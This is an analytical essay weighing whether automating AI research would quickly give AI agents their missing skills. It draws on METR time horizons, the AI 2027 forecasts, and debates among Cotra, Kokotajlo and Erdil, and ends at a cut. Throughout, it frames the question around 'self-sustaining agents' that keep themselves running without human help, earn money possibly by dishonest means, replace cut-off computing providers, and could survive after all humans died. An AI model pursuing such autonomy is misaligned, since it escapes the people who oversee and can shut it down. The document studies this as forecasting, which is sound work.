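# Whether automated AI research would quickly close the skill gaps of AI agents

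## Which skills do AI agents still lack, and how is AI research done?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. For example, an agent repairing a broken program reads the code, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. AI companies use agents heavily to develop their next generation of models. When AI systems do part or all of the work of developing better AI systems, it is usually called AI research automation.

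The best AI agents finish some programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day, but they do much other work worse than an ordinary employee. A skill gap is an ability that a task requires and that current agents lack or have only unreliably. Some forecasters think that once agents master the engineering side of AI research, automated research will soon close the remaining gaps. Critics answer that research itself requires the missing skills.

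The dispute matters most for the self-sustaining agent, one that could keep itself running, paid for and repaired without human help. Such an agent would have to earn money, by selling its work or by dishonest means. It would have to rent computers, maintain their software and find new ones when a provider closed its account. It would have to satisfy banks, customers and officials, who would often want a name and a signature. And it would have to recover when a customer refused to pay or an update broke its own code. Very little of this is AI research, though AI companies need much of it too. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted in July 2025, lists raising money, hiring, and buying or renting hardware among the functions on which AI research depends. A research organisation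 with no people in it would have to handle these functions too.

### The skills in dispute

Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is the ability to choose experiments worth running and interpret their results correctly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, recently asked models to design new tests of AI ability, a small piece of real research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models could presumably have written the code for any of these tests, so their weakness here seems to be judgment.

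Long-horizon coherence is the ability to pursue a goal and keep an accurate picture of the work over days, weeks or months. For example, an agent might spend three weeks moving a company's records to a new database. On the second day, it leaves one old table alone because the payroll system still reads from it. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so by the fifteenth day that text may no longer include the reason, and the agent deletes the table. Agents keep notes to guard against this, but they have to write down the right things and look them up at the right moment.

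A third gap is learning from few examples. A bookkeeper who has seen two of a firm's odd invoices can usually handle the next one. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so an agent must either record the lesson in its notes or treat every odd invoice as if it were the first. On one well-known test, this gap has nearly closed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out by playing. However, learning a short game is much easier to test than learning a job over several months.

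Transfer means doing well at tasks unlike those in a system's training. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. This works best where a computer can check the answer. A model can practise on a million programming problems, but nobody has a program that can mark lease negotiations automatically, so an agent that has to negotiate a lease relies on whatever carries over from its other training. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

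Agents also lack reliability. If an agent gets each step of a twenty-step job right 90% of the time, and errors are independent and fatal, it finishes the whole job about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. Real agents catch and repair some of their own mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic as a forecast, but even a small error rate can rule out long unattended work. Success rates also vary widely between related tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside OpenAI succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

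### One research project, from idea to decision

A hypothetical but ordinary project shows where researchers use these skills. Someone on a team suspects that the training data contains too many near-copies of the same web pages, and that the model would improve without them. The team has dozens of similar ideas and cannot pursue them all, so choosing this one already requires judgment.

The team then has to choose an experiment. Training a full-sized model twice, once with the copies and once without, would cost far too much, so the team decides to train two small models that differ only in their data. It has to decide how small they can be, because some effects show up in small models and vanish in large ones. It also has to choose the tests on which to compare the models, and how many times to repeat each run so that luck does not decide the outcome. These choices take judgment too, and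 a mistake here can make the rest of the project worthless without anybody noticing.

The coding is research engineering, which means writing, running and debugging the code for experiments that somebody has already chosen. An engineer or an agent writes a filter that finds near-copies among billions of pages, fits it into the existing data software and fixes what breaks. The training run that follows may take several days on a few hundred chips. Chips fail, programs crash, and the error curve, which should fall smoothly, may suddenly jump. Keeping the run going is mostly engineering, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that overseeing a large run also involves rules of thumb and interventions on the spot.

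Suppose the results show that the filtered model does better on two tests and worse on a third. Drawing the charts is engineering, but working out what the third result means takes judgment, because it could be noise, a real drawback of filtering, or a bug that made the filter throw away most of the computer code in the data. Finally, somebody decides whether to repeat the comparison at a larger size, change the filter or drop the idea. This decision commits the most money, and it depends on all the earlier steps.

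The line between scientific and engineering work in AI research is blurry. Toner and colleagues divide the research into the tasks of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and allocating computing power, and those of research engineers, such as writing code, monitoring runs and fixing bugs. They count "interpreting unexpected results" as a scientist's task, but when they sort a broader list of activities, they put analysing results on the engineering side. Chan and colleagues place writing and debugging code under the design of experiments. A claim that AI has automated some percentage of research therefore depends a good deal on how the tasks are classified.

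People in the field also disagree about how much judgment ordinary progress needs. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes most of the field's progress as a loop in which researchers scale up some part of a working system, see what breaks, find an engineering fix, and scale it again. He grants that ideas such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, come along now and then, and thinks AI cannot yet invent ideas that radical. If most progress comes from the loop, it may not have to. The loop still involves choosing what to scale and which fix to trust, however, and much of the disagreement is about how hard those choices are.

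### Labour and computing power

Every such project uses labour, which is the working time of people or agents, and computing power, or compute, which is time on the specialised chips that train and run models. Agents can add a great deal of labour quickly because a company can run many copies at once, day and night. Chan and colleagues note that it can do so only while it has the compute.

Suppose a company's chips allow twenty comparisons a week like the one above. With ten times as many coders, the code would be ready sooner and have fewer bugs, but the company would still run twenty comparisons a week. It might run more if the extra coders reduced the compute each one needs, which is a common engineering task. The choice of which twenty to run matters more and more. Researchers prize good judgment partly because a team that chooses well wastes less compute.

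Labour and computing power are also not fully separate inputs. Agents run on chips, so a company that wants more labour from them needs more computing power. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

### What agents could do by late 2026

The best-known yardstick is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR collects tasks, measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each, lets a model attempt them all and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

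p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The same curve gives a horizon for any other level of success. With b equal to 1, the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are only a quarter as long as those it completes half the time.

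Clark reports that horizons grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, reaching about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027, but this is an extrapolation.

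The 27 hours are how long a person would take, and an agent may need much less time or more. The tasks have answers that a computer can check, and much real work does not, so the figure does not mean that an agent can do half of all jobs of that length. Estimates at the top of the range are also rough because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed the human times for them, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. For the model with the 12-hour horizon, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help.

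Results from everyday work look weaker. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. If that is a fair sample, the task length at which agents succeed half the time on OpenAI's own research is somewhere near two to four hours, far below 27. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) converts the models' general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success. These are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may not reflect a lack of skill. If more than a fifth of the requests at a given length are impossible or hopelessly vague, no agent can reach 80% on them. But vague requests are a normal part of research, and an employee who gets one can often find out what the sender wanted. Epoch AI's Hong (2026), in *How good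 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

AI companies divide research work between agents and people roughly along the line between engineering and judgment. Agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, according to the *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a company post from September 2026, describes the same arrangement in nearly the same words, so the two accounts may not be independent. It adds that people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

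OpenAI also announced in that post that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still define these tasks, but that is only weak evidence that agents couldn't. A company might have people make these decisions because its agents choose badly or because it wants to stay in control of what it builds, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

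## How does the argument from research engineering to all other skills run?

Some forecasters expect this division of labour between agents and people to be brief. The forecaster Eli Lifland gives their argument in episode 50 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2026). AI could soon take over all the coding at a leading AI company, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything people do with their minds, could follow within months or a year.

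Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. AI agents soon become competent research engineers.
2. With such agents, AI research goes much faster, even while people still choose the experiments.
3. The faster research produces AI with the missing research skills, above all judgment, so that AI can do all of the research.
4. Fully automated research then removes the remaining weaknesses of AI agents, including those that have little to do with research.
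5. Getting from competent engineers to the end of this sequence takes months or a few years.

If all five premises hold, someone can estimate when self-sustaining agents could arrive by forecasting when premise 1 will become true and adding a few years at most. They don't need to forecast separately when AI will learn to deal with banks or recover from a bad update.

### The 2023 dialogue

This form of the argument goes back to November 2023, when Habryka moderated a three-hour written discussion between three forecasters in *AI Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median estimate of 4 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said 13 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch said 40.

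Cotra used to think that companies might need to train AI on very long tasks, mainly to make it good at learning new things. The models of 2023 were poor at this, and she did not see them improving much. But she came to think that AI could speed up AI research without that skill, because a company could train a system directly to do the engineering. In that case, she wrote, maybe she should just be obsessed with forecasting when a system could replace machine-learning research engineers, "because after that point progress is very fast". Kokotajlo agreed. Her remark was tentative, and the quoted words cover premises 2 through 5.

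Cotra did not expect AI engineers to be as flexible as humans, whose brains evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah but turned out to be able to build rockets and run companies. She expected them to have coding instincts from their training, much as grizzly bears are born with instincts for catching salmon. A prehistoric baby brought to the present could grow up to be a programmer, but she thought an AI engineer with a body would not quickly learn to hunt antelope. She expected AI that learns as flexibly as people to come only a few years after these less general systems, which would already have sped up research.

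The bear image makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, since AI can become a good engineer without becoming good at everything. But it makes premises 3 and 4 harder to satisfy, because a specialist may lack many other skills. Cotra herself thought such systems might leave "a bunch of awkward gaps", so she found Erdil's much slower forecast plausible.

Kokotajlo was more confident about premise 2. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was not very far from being a remote engineer who thinks at ten times human speed. With that engineer, he said, his own team at OpenAI could go "something like 10x faster", and he thought the same probably held for most of OpenAI's research. He later clarified that he meant progress in algorithms, because the supply of chips would not grow ten times faster. His estimate is an insider's guess about a tool nobody had used yet. Cotra thought a tenfold speedup was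 a lot. She expected an AI that seemed to do an engineer's work to provide a smaller speedup at first, and to reach tenfold after companies had changed how they worked to make better use of it.

Habryka wondered whether more engineers would help much if recent progress had come mostly from more computing power. Kokotajlo replied that roughly half had come from better algorithms, and that plenty of easy improvements were left. Erdil worried that the agents of the early 2030s would lose coherence in long work and lack good intuitions about which research to pursue. Kokotajlo expected these weaknesses to shrink within a few years. In the meantime, he said, agents without good research taste could still speed up progress substantially just by doing the engineering. Premise 2 therefore doesn't depend on agents having judgment, which they would need only later, when he expected research to have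 supplied it.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo later left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In April 2025 he, Lifland and several colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing people at everything within about a year. The forecasts behind it replace the loose sequence in the 2023 dialogue with a series of milestones.

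The argument starts with the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than an AI company's best engineer. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 agents at that speed for each of its human research engineers. The coding tasks include implementing experiments but not coming up with them or deciding which matter most, so a system could meet the definition and still choose experiments badly.

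In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect coding to come first because there is plenty of natural data to learn from and because code is easier to evaluate than a choice of experiment. In their main scenario, the superhuman coder does not automate research completely. Elite human scientists direct large teams of agents, which carry out the scientists' ideas almost at once. Teams no longer spend days writing code, so they can keep the company's chips busy. Agents can also check each experiment for bugs before it starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make algorithmic progress about five times faster. That is far less than the speed-up in coding itself, because people would still need time to think and experiments would still take time to run.

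The AI Futures Project's newer *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) uses somewhat different milestones. It starts from an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. A present-day company using only automated coders would go as fast as one with human coders and no AI. This milestone is easier to reach than the earlier one because it doesn't require 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. The two chains compare as follows.

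| Stage | AI 2027 (April 2025) | AI Futures Model (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Superhuman coder: better than the best engineer's pace, in large numbers | Automated coder: can replace all human coders at the company |
| All AI research | Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's job, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many copies | Superhuman AI researcher: matches the top researcher's judgment and makes human researchers unnecessary |
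| Beyond the best researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher: ahead of the best researcher by twice the best researcher's lead over the median one | Superintelligent AI researcher: nearly the same definition |
| Expert at everything | No separate milestone | Top-human-expert-dominating AI: at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Beyond all experts | Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | Artificial superintelligence: the same idea, for virtually all cognitive tasks |

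Premise 3 corresponds to the step from the coding row to the research row. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what might separate a superhuman coder from a superhuman researcher. They give a 15% probability that the first superhuman coder is also a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one. They give a 55% probability that the coder's training did not teach it some of the skills, so the company has to build new training exercises, such as replicating a paper, predicting the result of an experiment before it runs, or predicting the breakthroughs of the six months after the model's training data ends. In a little over half of these cases, the exercises also need much more computing power than the coder's training did. They give the remaining 30% to the possibility that the gap is a scientific problem. For example, research may require learning from little data, and existing methods may not be able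 to teach that.

The new exercises are hard to mark because no program can check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that many coding tasks are also hard to mark, such as writing clean, secure code that does what the scientist had in mind, and that whatever worked for those may work again with some tinkering. This is reasonable, since a system that met their definition would have had to learn such tasks somehow, but it does not show that the same method would teach judgment. Predicting the result of an experiment at least has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to get it, and large experiments are expensive. If the old method fails, Kokotajlo and Lifland count the gap as a scientific problem.

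### How judgment enters the model

The December 2025 model handles premise 3 differently, using separate quantities for coding and research taste, which here includes setting the overall direction of the research. In his AXRP interview, Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labour, with judgment fixed at today's level, would make software research only about 15 times faster in the model, because the company would run out of computing power for experiments. He expects any very fast acceleration to come mostly from better judgment, which gets more out of each experiment.

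He describes the resulting feedback loop with two numbers. Let S be software efficiency, roughly how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R be the stock of research it has accumulated. Raising S tenfold takes β tenfold increases in R, so R grows in proportion to S^β. The number β captures diminishing returns, because a higher β means that each improvement takes more research than the last. But better software also has better judgment. In the simplest version, each tenfold increase in S brings M tenfold increases in research effort, which is the rate at which R grows. Putting these together gives

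dR/dt ∝ S^M ∝ R^(M/β)

If M is greater than β, each doubling of R takes less time than the one before, even with no new chips. If M is smaller, each doubling takes longer, and the company needs more chips to keep up the pace. The AI Futures Project reports that judgment alone makes successive doublings faster in 38% of its simulations. Some of its simulated accelerations end before reaching superintelligence.

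M is a guess based on some evidence. The team asked people how much better the judgment of the best researchers is than that of the median researcher at an AI company, and looked at how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other domains. Nobody has measured how fast research judgment improves as software gets better. The model also assumes that judgment does improve along with software in general, leaving only the rate uncertain. Somebody who thinks judgment needs a separate discovery would object to that assumption, whatever the value of M.

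Premise 5 also depends partly on premise 1. Lifland argues that if full coding automation comes soon, that would suggest AI abilities do not take very much computing power and algorithmic progress to reach, so the later milestones should come quickly too. Kokotajlo is less sure of this link. He suggests that if coding automation comes later, the remaining milestones might follow even faster, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then.

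### Two routes from coding to judgment

AI research takes more than coding, and people who accept premise 3 can have either of two explanations in mind for where the other skills come from. On the bootstrapping route, automated coding speeds up research enough to create them. On the generalisation route, the training that produces excellent coders also produces most of the other research skills.

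On the bootstrapping route, AI can lack judgment at first because human scientists supply it. The scientists use fast AI engineers to find out how to train a model that has judgment, and once they succeed, that model takes over their part of the work. This route requires the search to succeed. It also requires premise 2, because without a large speed-up the search would take about as long as it would have anyway. Cotra's 2023 version clearly took this route, because her bears are good at one thing and bad at transfer.

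The generalisation route does not need premise 2 at this stage. Suppose that training a model to finish month-long coding projects teaches it to notice when it is stuck, drop a bad plan and tell a real improvement from a lucky run. The model may then already have most of what a scientist needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that great engineers and great scientists might share these habits and differ mainly in what they know. They add that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines.

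The argument therefore needs premises 1, 4 and 5, plus either generalisation or both premises 2 and 3. An objection to one of these two routes may leave the other open. Suppose a critic shows that the number of experiments a company can run limits its research, and that faster coding hardly helps. This would seriously weaken the bootstrapping route, but a coder that already has good judgment would still be an automated researcher, and it would make better use of the experiments the company can run. Premise 5 might still fail, though, because the shortage of chips could slow what comes afterwards.

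Suppose instead that a critic shows that excellent AI coders can have terrible judgment. METR's staff found something like this when models designed tests of AI ability that were no use to the staff, although those models were not yet automated coders. Such a finding would weaken the generalisation route but barely affect the bootstrapping route, which assumes from the start that the coders lack judgment and relies on people to make up for it.

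But if defenders of the argument answer the shortage of chips by appealing to generalisation, and the lack of generalisation by appealing to faster research, they have not yet shown that either route works. They have to defend one route against the objections that apply to it, or explain how the two combine.

The AI 2027 team expects something close to a combination, in which a coder may pick up some judgment in training and research that is already faster could then supply the rest. The more judgment the coder starts with, the less the faster research has to add. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of the median researcher at a leading AI company, although their definition does not require it. The companion forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland puts the coder's research taste lower, at about the 25th percentile. Kokotajlo and Lifland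 also give only a 15% chance to full generalisation, so getting from coder to researcher would probably take more work.

Neither route is enough to establish premise 4. An AI that can do all of AI research might still be like one of Cotra's bears, with a wider range of instincts but no skill at keeping a customer or dealing with an official. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely partly on transfer. They think an AI that is extremely good at AI research would have many skills that carry over to other fields, especially if companies also train it in environments meant to teach general skills. But the team describes the step from research ability to general ability in its December 2025 model as very rough, so the model supports premise 4 much less than it supports the earlier steps.

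Kokotajlo also has a bootstrapping answer to premise 4. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says he expects companies to automate AI research first, and then make the breakthroughs that lead to AI learning on the job from as little data as people need. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 post, he names continual learning and learning from little data as the two limitations of current AI he finds most plausible, but he doubts that either has to be solved before research can be automated. Agents might make up for them with large collections of notes, regular updates to the model's settings, or what all the other deployed copies have learned. He thinks the real solutions would come soon after automation, because AI would by then be doing the research.

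## Is the argument circular?

Both routes from coding to full research start from agents that are already competent engineers. In the 2023 discussion that Habryka moderated, Ege Erdil doubted that AI would get even that far by 2030. He expected AI to help with AI research but not to do everything an engineer does. He thought agents might lose coherence, have poor intuitions about research directions, and be unable to debug complex code.

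These weaknesses matter more to the argument than, say, being bad at negotiating leases, because they are weaknesses at research itself. If agents lose track of a project after a few days, they cannot carry out the long project that would teach agents to keep track. Anyone who expects automated research to solve this problem seems to assume it is already solved.

Erdil's view is clearest in the probabilities he gave later in the discussion. Kokotajlo had sketched a six-stage scenario and asked how likely AGI by 2027 would seem at each stage if the scenario came true. In stage 4, AI assistants roughly double the productivity of researchers at leading AI companies. In stage 5, a new system does basically all the research at its company, while people watch the results improve and make suggestions. Between these two stages, Kokotajlo's estimate rose from 90% to 95%, Cotra's from 75% to 87%, and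 Erdil's from 30% to 95%. Erdil found it hard to imagine that an AI could do basically all the work of running an AI lab before AGI had arrived.

Running a lab includes raising money, hiring people and buying hardware, so an AI that did all of this would be generally capable almost by definition. Another participant objected that Kokotajlo had described AI doing only the research, with people as its managers. Erdil agreed that this was different, but he did not expect a system that could automate research and not the rest of a lab's work. If one appeared, he would raise his estimate only a little above 30%, or perhaps not at all.

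This concession weakens the charge of circularity but helps the forecasters very little. If an AI could do the research without being generally capable, then automated research does not presuppose every skill that a self-sustaining agent needs. But Erdil also doubted that such a system would soon lead to general capability, so he still disagrees with the forecasters about premises 4 and 5, which concern what automated research achieves and how fast.

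In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) does not expect a research-only AI. He argues that real workplaces are messy, and that people who picture research as writing code and reasoning about results leave out much of the detail. He concludes that automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. If he is right, the argument is useless for forecasting rather than circular, because AI would learn to do research at about the same time as most other desk jobs. He calls his arguments against a sudden software-driven acceleration, including this one, "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that within ten years algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the supply of chips no more than doubles.

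The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) puts the charge more sharply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He has heard people who expect very fast progress reply that companies are drilling models in narrow skills to build a superhuman AI researcher, and that a million copies of it will then work out how AI can learn from experience. Patel finds this very implausible, and it reminds him of the old joke about the business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. He notes that people have worked on the problem for the better part of a century, and that the automated researcher would lack "the basic learning capabilities that children have".

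The joke applies only if each copy contributes nothing, because a million small contributions may add up to a large one. Researchers also don't need to have a skill to build a machine that has it. IBM's engineers built the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, though none of them could have beaten him. The objection holds only when the research itself uses the missing skill. Learning from experience is a harder case because research does use it, since a scientist whose experiment fails is supposed to plan the next one differently.

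Patel also argues that if the companies expected automated researchers to solve learning on the job soon, they would not need to train today's models to make a consultant's slides. But the companies have to sell something in the meantime, so this training is weak evidence about what they expect.

### A test for each skill

For a given skill, let a be the level that agents have when they become competent engineers, r the level that AI research requires if no people take part, and s the level that a self-sustaining agent requires. Automated research can explain an improvement from r to s, but not from a to r, because research still depends on people until agents reach r. If a is at least r, the argument is not circular for that skill.

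The levels in the table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Skill | Level for a self-sustaining agent | Level for AI research | Is there a circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering | Moderate: maintaining its own software | High | No, premise 1 assumes it openly |
| Judgment about what is worth doing | Moderate: which jobs to take, what to spend | High for expensive experiments, lower for cheap ones | Yes |
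| Long-horizon coherence | Very high: as long as the agent runs | Disputed: at least one project | Yes, up to the length of a project |
| Learning from few examples | High: every customer and provider is different | Disputed | Only if research needs more than agents have |
| Recovering from errors | Very high: nobody else will step in | Moderate for small runs, high for the largest | Partly |
| Transfer to unfamiliar work | Wide | Narrow: one field, nearly all of it on computers | Only within that field |
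| Dealing with customers, banks and officials | High | None for the experiments themselves | No |
| Physical repair | None while it rents computers | None for software research | No |

Circularity is the biggest problem for the forecasters' argument when the missing skill is judgment. Research may need more judgment than a self-sustaining agent does, since such an agent could get by with the business sense of a careful shopkeeper. Automated research therefore cannot be what first brings agents' judgment up to the level of a good scientist's. For coherence, the argument is only partly circular. An agent that can complete a two-month project might do the research that produces an agent able to run for years, but something else has to make agents capable of two-month projects first.

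The argument is not circular in the bottom two rows, because comparing two small models doesn't require placating a bank. It would be circular there if "automated research" meant running the whole lab, which is why Erdil's two answers about stage 5 differ so much.

Physical work matters more if AI must keep growing its own population after every human has died, which is a stricter test than the self-sustaining agent has to meet. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, debate when AI could do this. Lee points to the unwritten knowledge in the semiconductor industry. If all its employees disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on much of this knowledge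 because it is profitable, or that AI will become general enough to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. She may be wrong, but her argument isn't circular, because an AI can study learning algorithms without knowing how to repair a chip factory.

### People can supply the judgment for a while

The forecasters' most direct reply is that agents can lack judgment at first because human scientists can supply it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent part of early 2026 trying to automate his own research, defends a version of this in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). He thinks agents have quite bad taste in many domains, and that it is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act. But his understanding is that much current progress comes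 from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend on clever ideas, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a lot. People would still provide the ideas and some of the taste, and agents might do months of work on a project alone.

Sometimes the human contribution can be small. When Greenblatt had agents work on very large software projects, they often made mistakes that would be obvious to someone who hardly knew the project, for example because the agents had lost sight of its larger aim. He expects that a person giving tips for fifteen minutes a day could help a lot, although he found that the agents weren't very good at using advice. However, these projects had clear goals, while a research lead also has to decide what the goals should be.

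People can also use the extra labour to work on the missing skill. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have created alone. A company could try to build exercises in research judgment the same way. Greenblatt warns that it is not easy to check whether a training environment is reasonable, so here too somebody with judgment has to review the results.

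This reply breaks the circle because the judgment comes from outside the AI, but it works only where people take part. An agent trying to improve itself with no company behind it would have no human research lead. It might hire one, but only if it could already earn money and deal with people. A company's human-led research could still produce a self-sustaining agent, but an agent that was a good engineer and a poor scientist could not count on becoming self-sustaining on its own.

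### Many fast experiments can replace some judgment

Agents might also make up for choosing badly by trying more things, which works surprisingly well on large software projects. Redwood Research's Greenblatt gave agents two projects that would have taken people between 3 and 30 person-years, and the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He attributes this to the work being easy to check. An agent can write tests, change the program, run the tests and keep whatever improves the score. Bad decisions do little harm because the next round of tests exposes them. In his safety research, he often compensated for the agents' poor taste by having them do a project much more thoroughly, which meant more low-value work.

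Most AI research is harder to check. Greenblatt notes that it typically needs either expensive tests or a fair amount of taste to come up with an idea, set up the experiment and interpret the result. He also gave the agents an AI research problem with an easily checked score, in which they had to improve something people had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding ideas, deciding which to pursue and dividing their effort, and seemed to spend most of their time on small adjustments.

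More volume would help less with expensive experiments, because a company cannot run many of them, so agents would have to learn more from each one. Greenblatt points out that getting more out of expensive resources than top human experts do amounts to having research taste at least as good as theirs. For expensive experiments, then, this reply depends on the skill that agents lack.

A reader's reply to Patel's essay applies the idea of volume to learning. A single agent may need a thousand times more data than a person to master a job. But a company with tens of thousands of copies at work could collect the data, notice which skills were missing, build the training exercises and update every copy, and so learn the job sooner than a person would. The reader makes an exception for war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars to learn how to win one. A self-sustaining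 agent can practise customer service thousands of times, but it would also meet many smaller exceptions, such as the closure of its only bank account, which may happen only once.

### A worked example with and without a human lead

Suppose that an agent writes flawless experiment code almost instantly but cannot tell a promising experiment from a poor one. The numbers in this example are invented. The agent's company has enough chips to run twenty comparisons a week, but before the agent arrived, its human coders could prepare only eight. One in twenty of the available ideas would improve the model, compared with one in four of the ideas that an experienced human lead chooses. A comparison always shows an improvement when the idea is good, and it shows one by luck 5% of the time when the idea is useless.

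| Who does the work | Comparisons a week | Good ideas found a week | Useless ideas that look good, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lead and human coders | 8 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Human lead and the agent | 20 | 5 | 0.75 |
| The agent alone | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| The agent alone, with experiments at a tenth of the cost | 200 | 10 | 9.5 |

With a human lead, the agent makes the team two and a half times as productive. Alone, it finds half as many good ideas as the people it replaced, although it runs more than twice as many experiments. About half of its apparent successes are false, and it would build on the false ones.

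The agent can catch most false successes without much judgment. If it repeats every comparison that comes out well, it runs about two more comparisons a week, and false successes fall from about one a week to about one every twenty weeks. A fixed rule can therefore do part of a scientist's job of interpreting results, at least when chance is the only source of error, but no such rule helps the agent choose what to try.

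Suppose the original team would take five years to find out how to train good judgment, and that finding good ideas twice as fast would halve that time. The lead and the agent together would take two years, and the agent alone would take ten. The agent would eventually succeed because even random choices are sometimes right, but it would not fix its weaknesses quickly.

In the last row, a comparison costs a tenth as much, and the agent alone finds twice as many good ideas as it did with the lead's help at the old cost. This assumes that cheap experiments give the right answer, which Erdil doubts. In his view, most of the important software improvements in AI appear to work only at large computing scales. If so, the agent would waste much of the work in the last row on ideas that do not matter for large models, and it would miss some that do.

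### Agents may need only a low level of skill to start

The agent in the example never gets completely stuck, but real agents might. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three degrees of automation in any sector of the economy. At adequacy, machines make at least some progress with no people involved. At parity, removing the machines would slow progress more than removing all the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed progress up.

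Agriculture has not even reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters greatly increase what farmers grow, but if nobody did any farm work, the machines would stop and output would fall to zero. One missing ability can cancel out a lot of help with other tasks. Cotra suspects that AI research is still in this position. She thinks that if companies replaced all their researchers and engineers with huge teams of today's agents, the agents would probably get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She is not certain, since agents can already run for a long time, direct other agents and leave each other notes. Tens of thousands of them might write a lot of terrible code but still move the field forward a little over several years.

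If agents need only enough judgment to reach adequacy, the argument is much less circular than Erdil's objection suggests, because agents could begin improving themselves with far less skill than a good scientist has. But barely adequate agents would make progress extremely slowly, and Cotra notes that no company would hand over its research to them. Premise 5 depends on agents making progress in months, which would require much more skill than getting started.

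She expects AI to cross this gap in a few years. She forecasts adequacy in AI research within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AI would probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. People would still be doing much of the research between adequacy and parity, so her forecast does not depend on barely adequate agents working alone.

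### Ordinary progress could supply the missing skills

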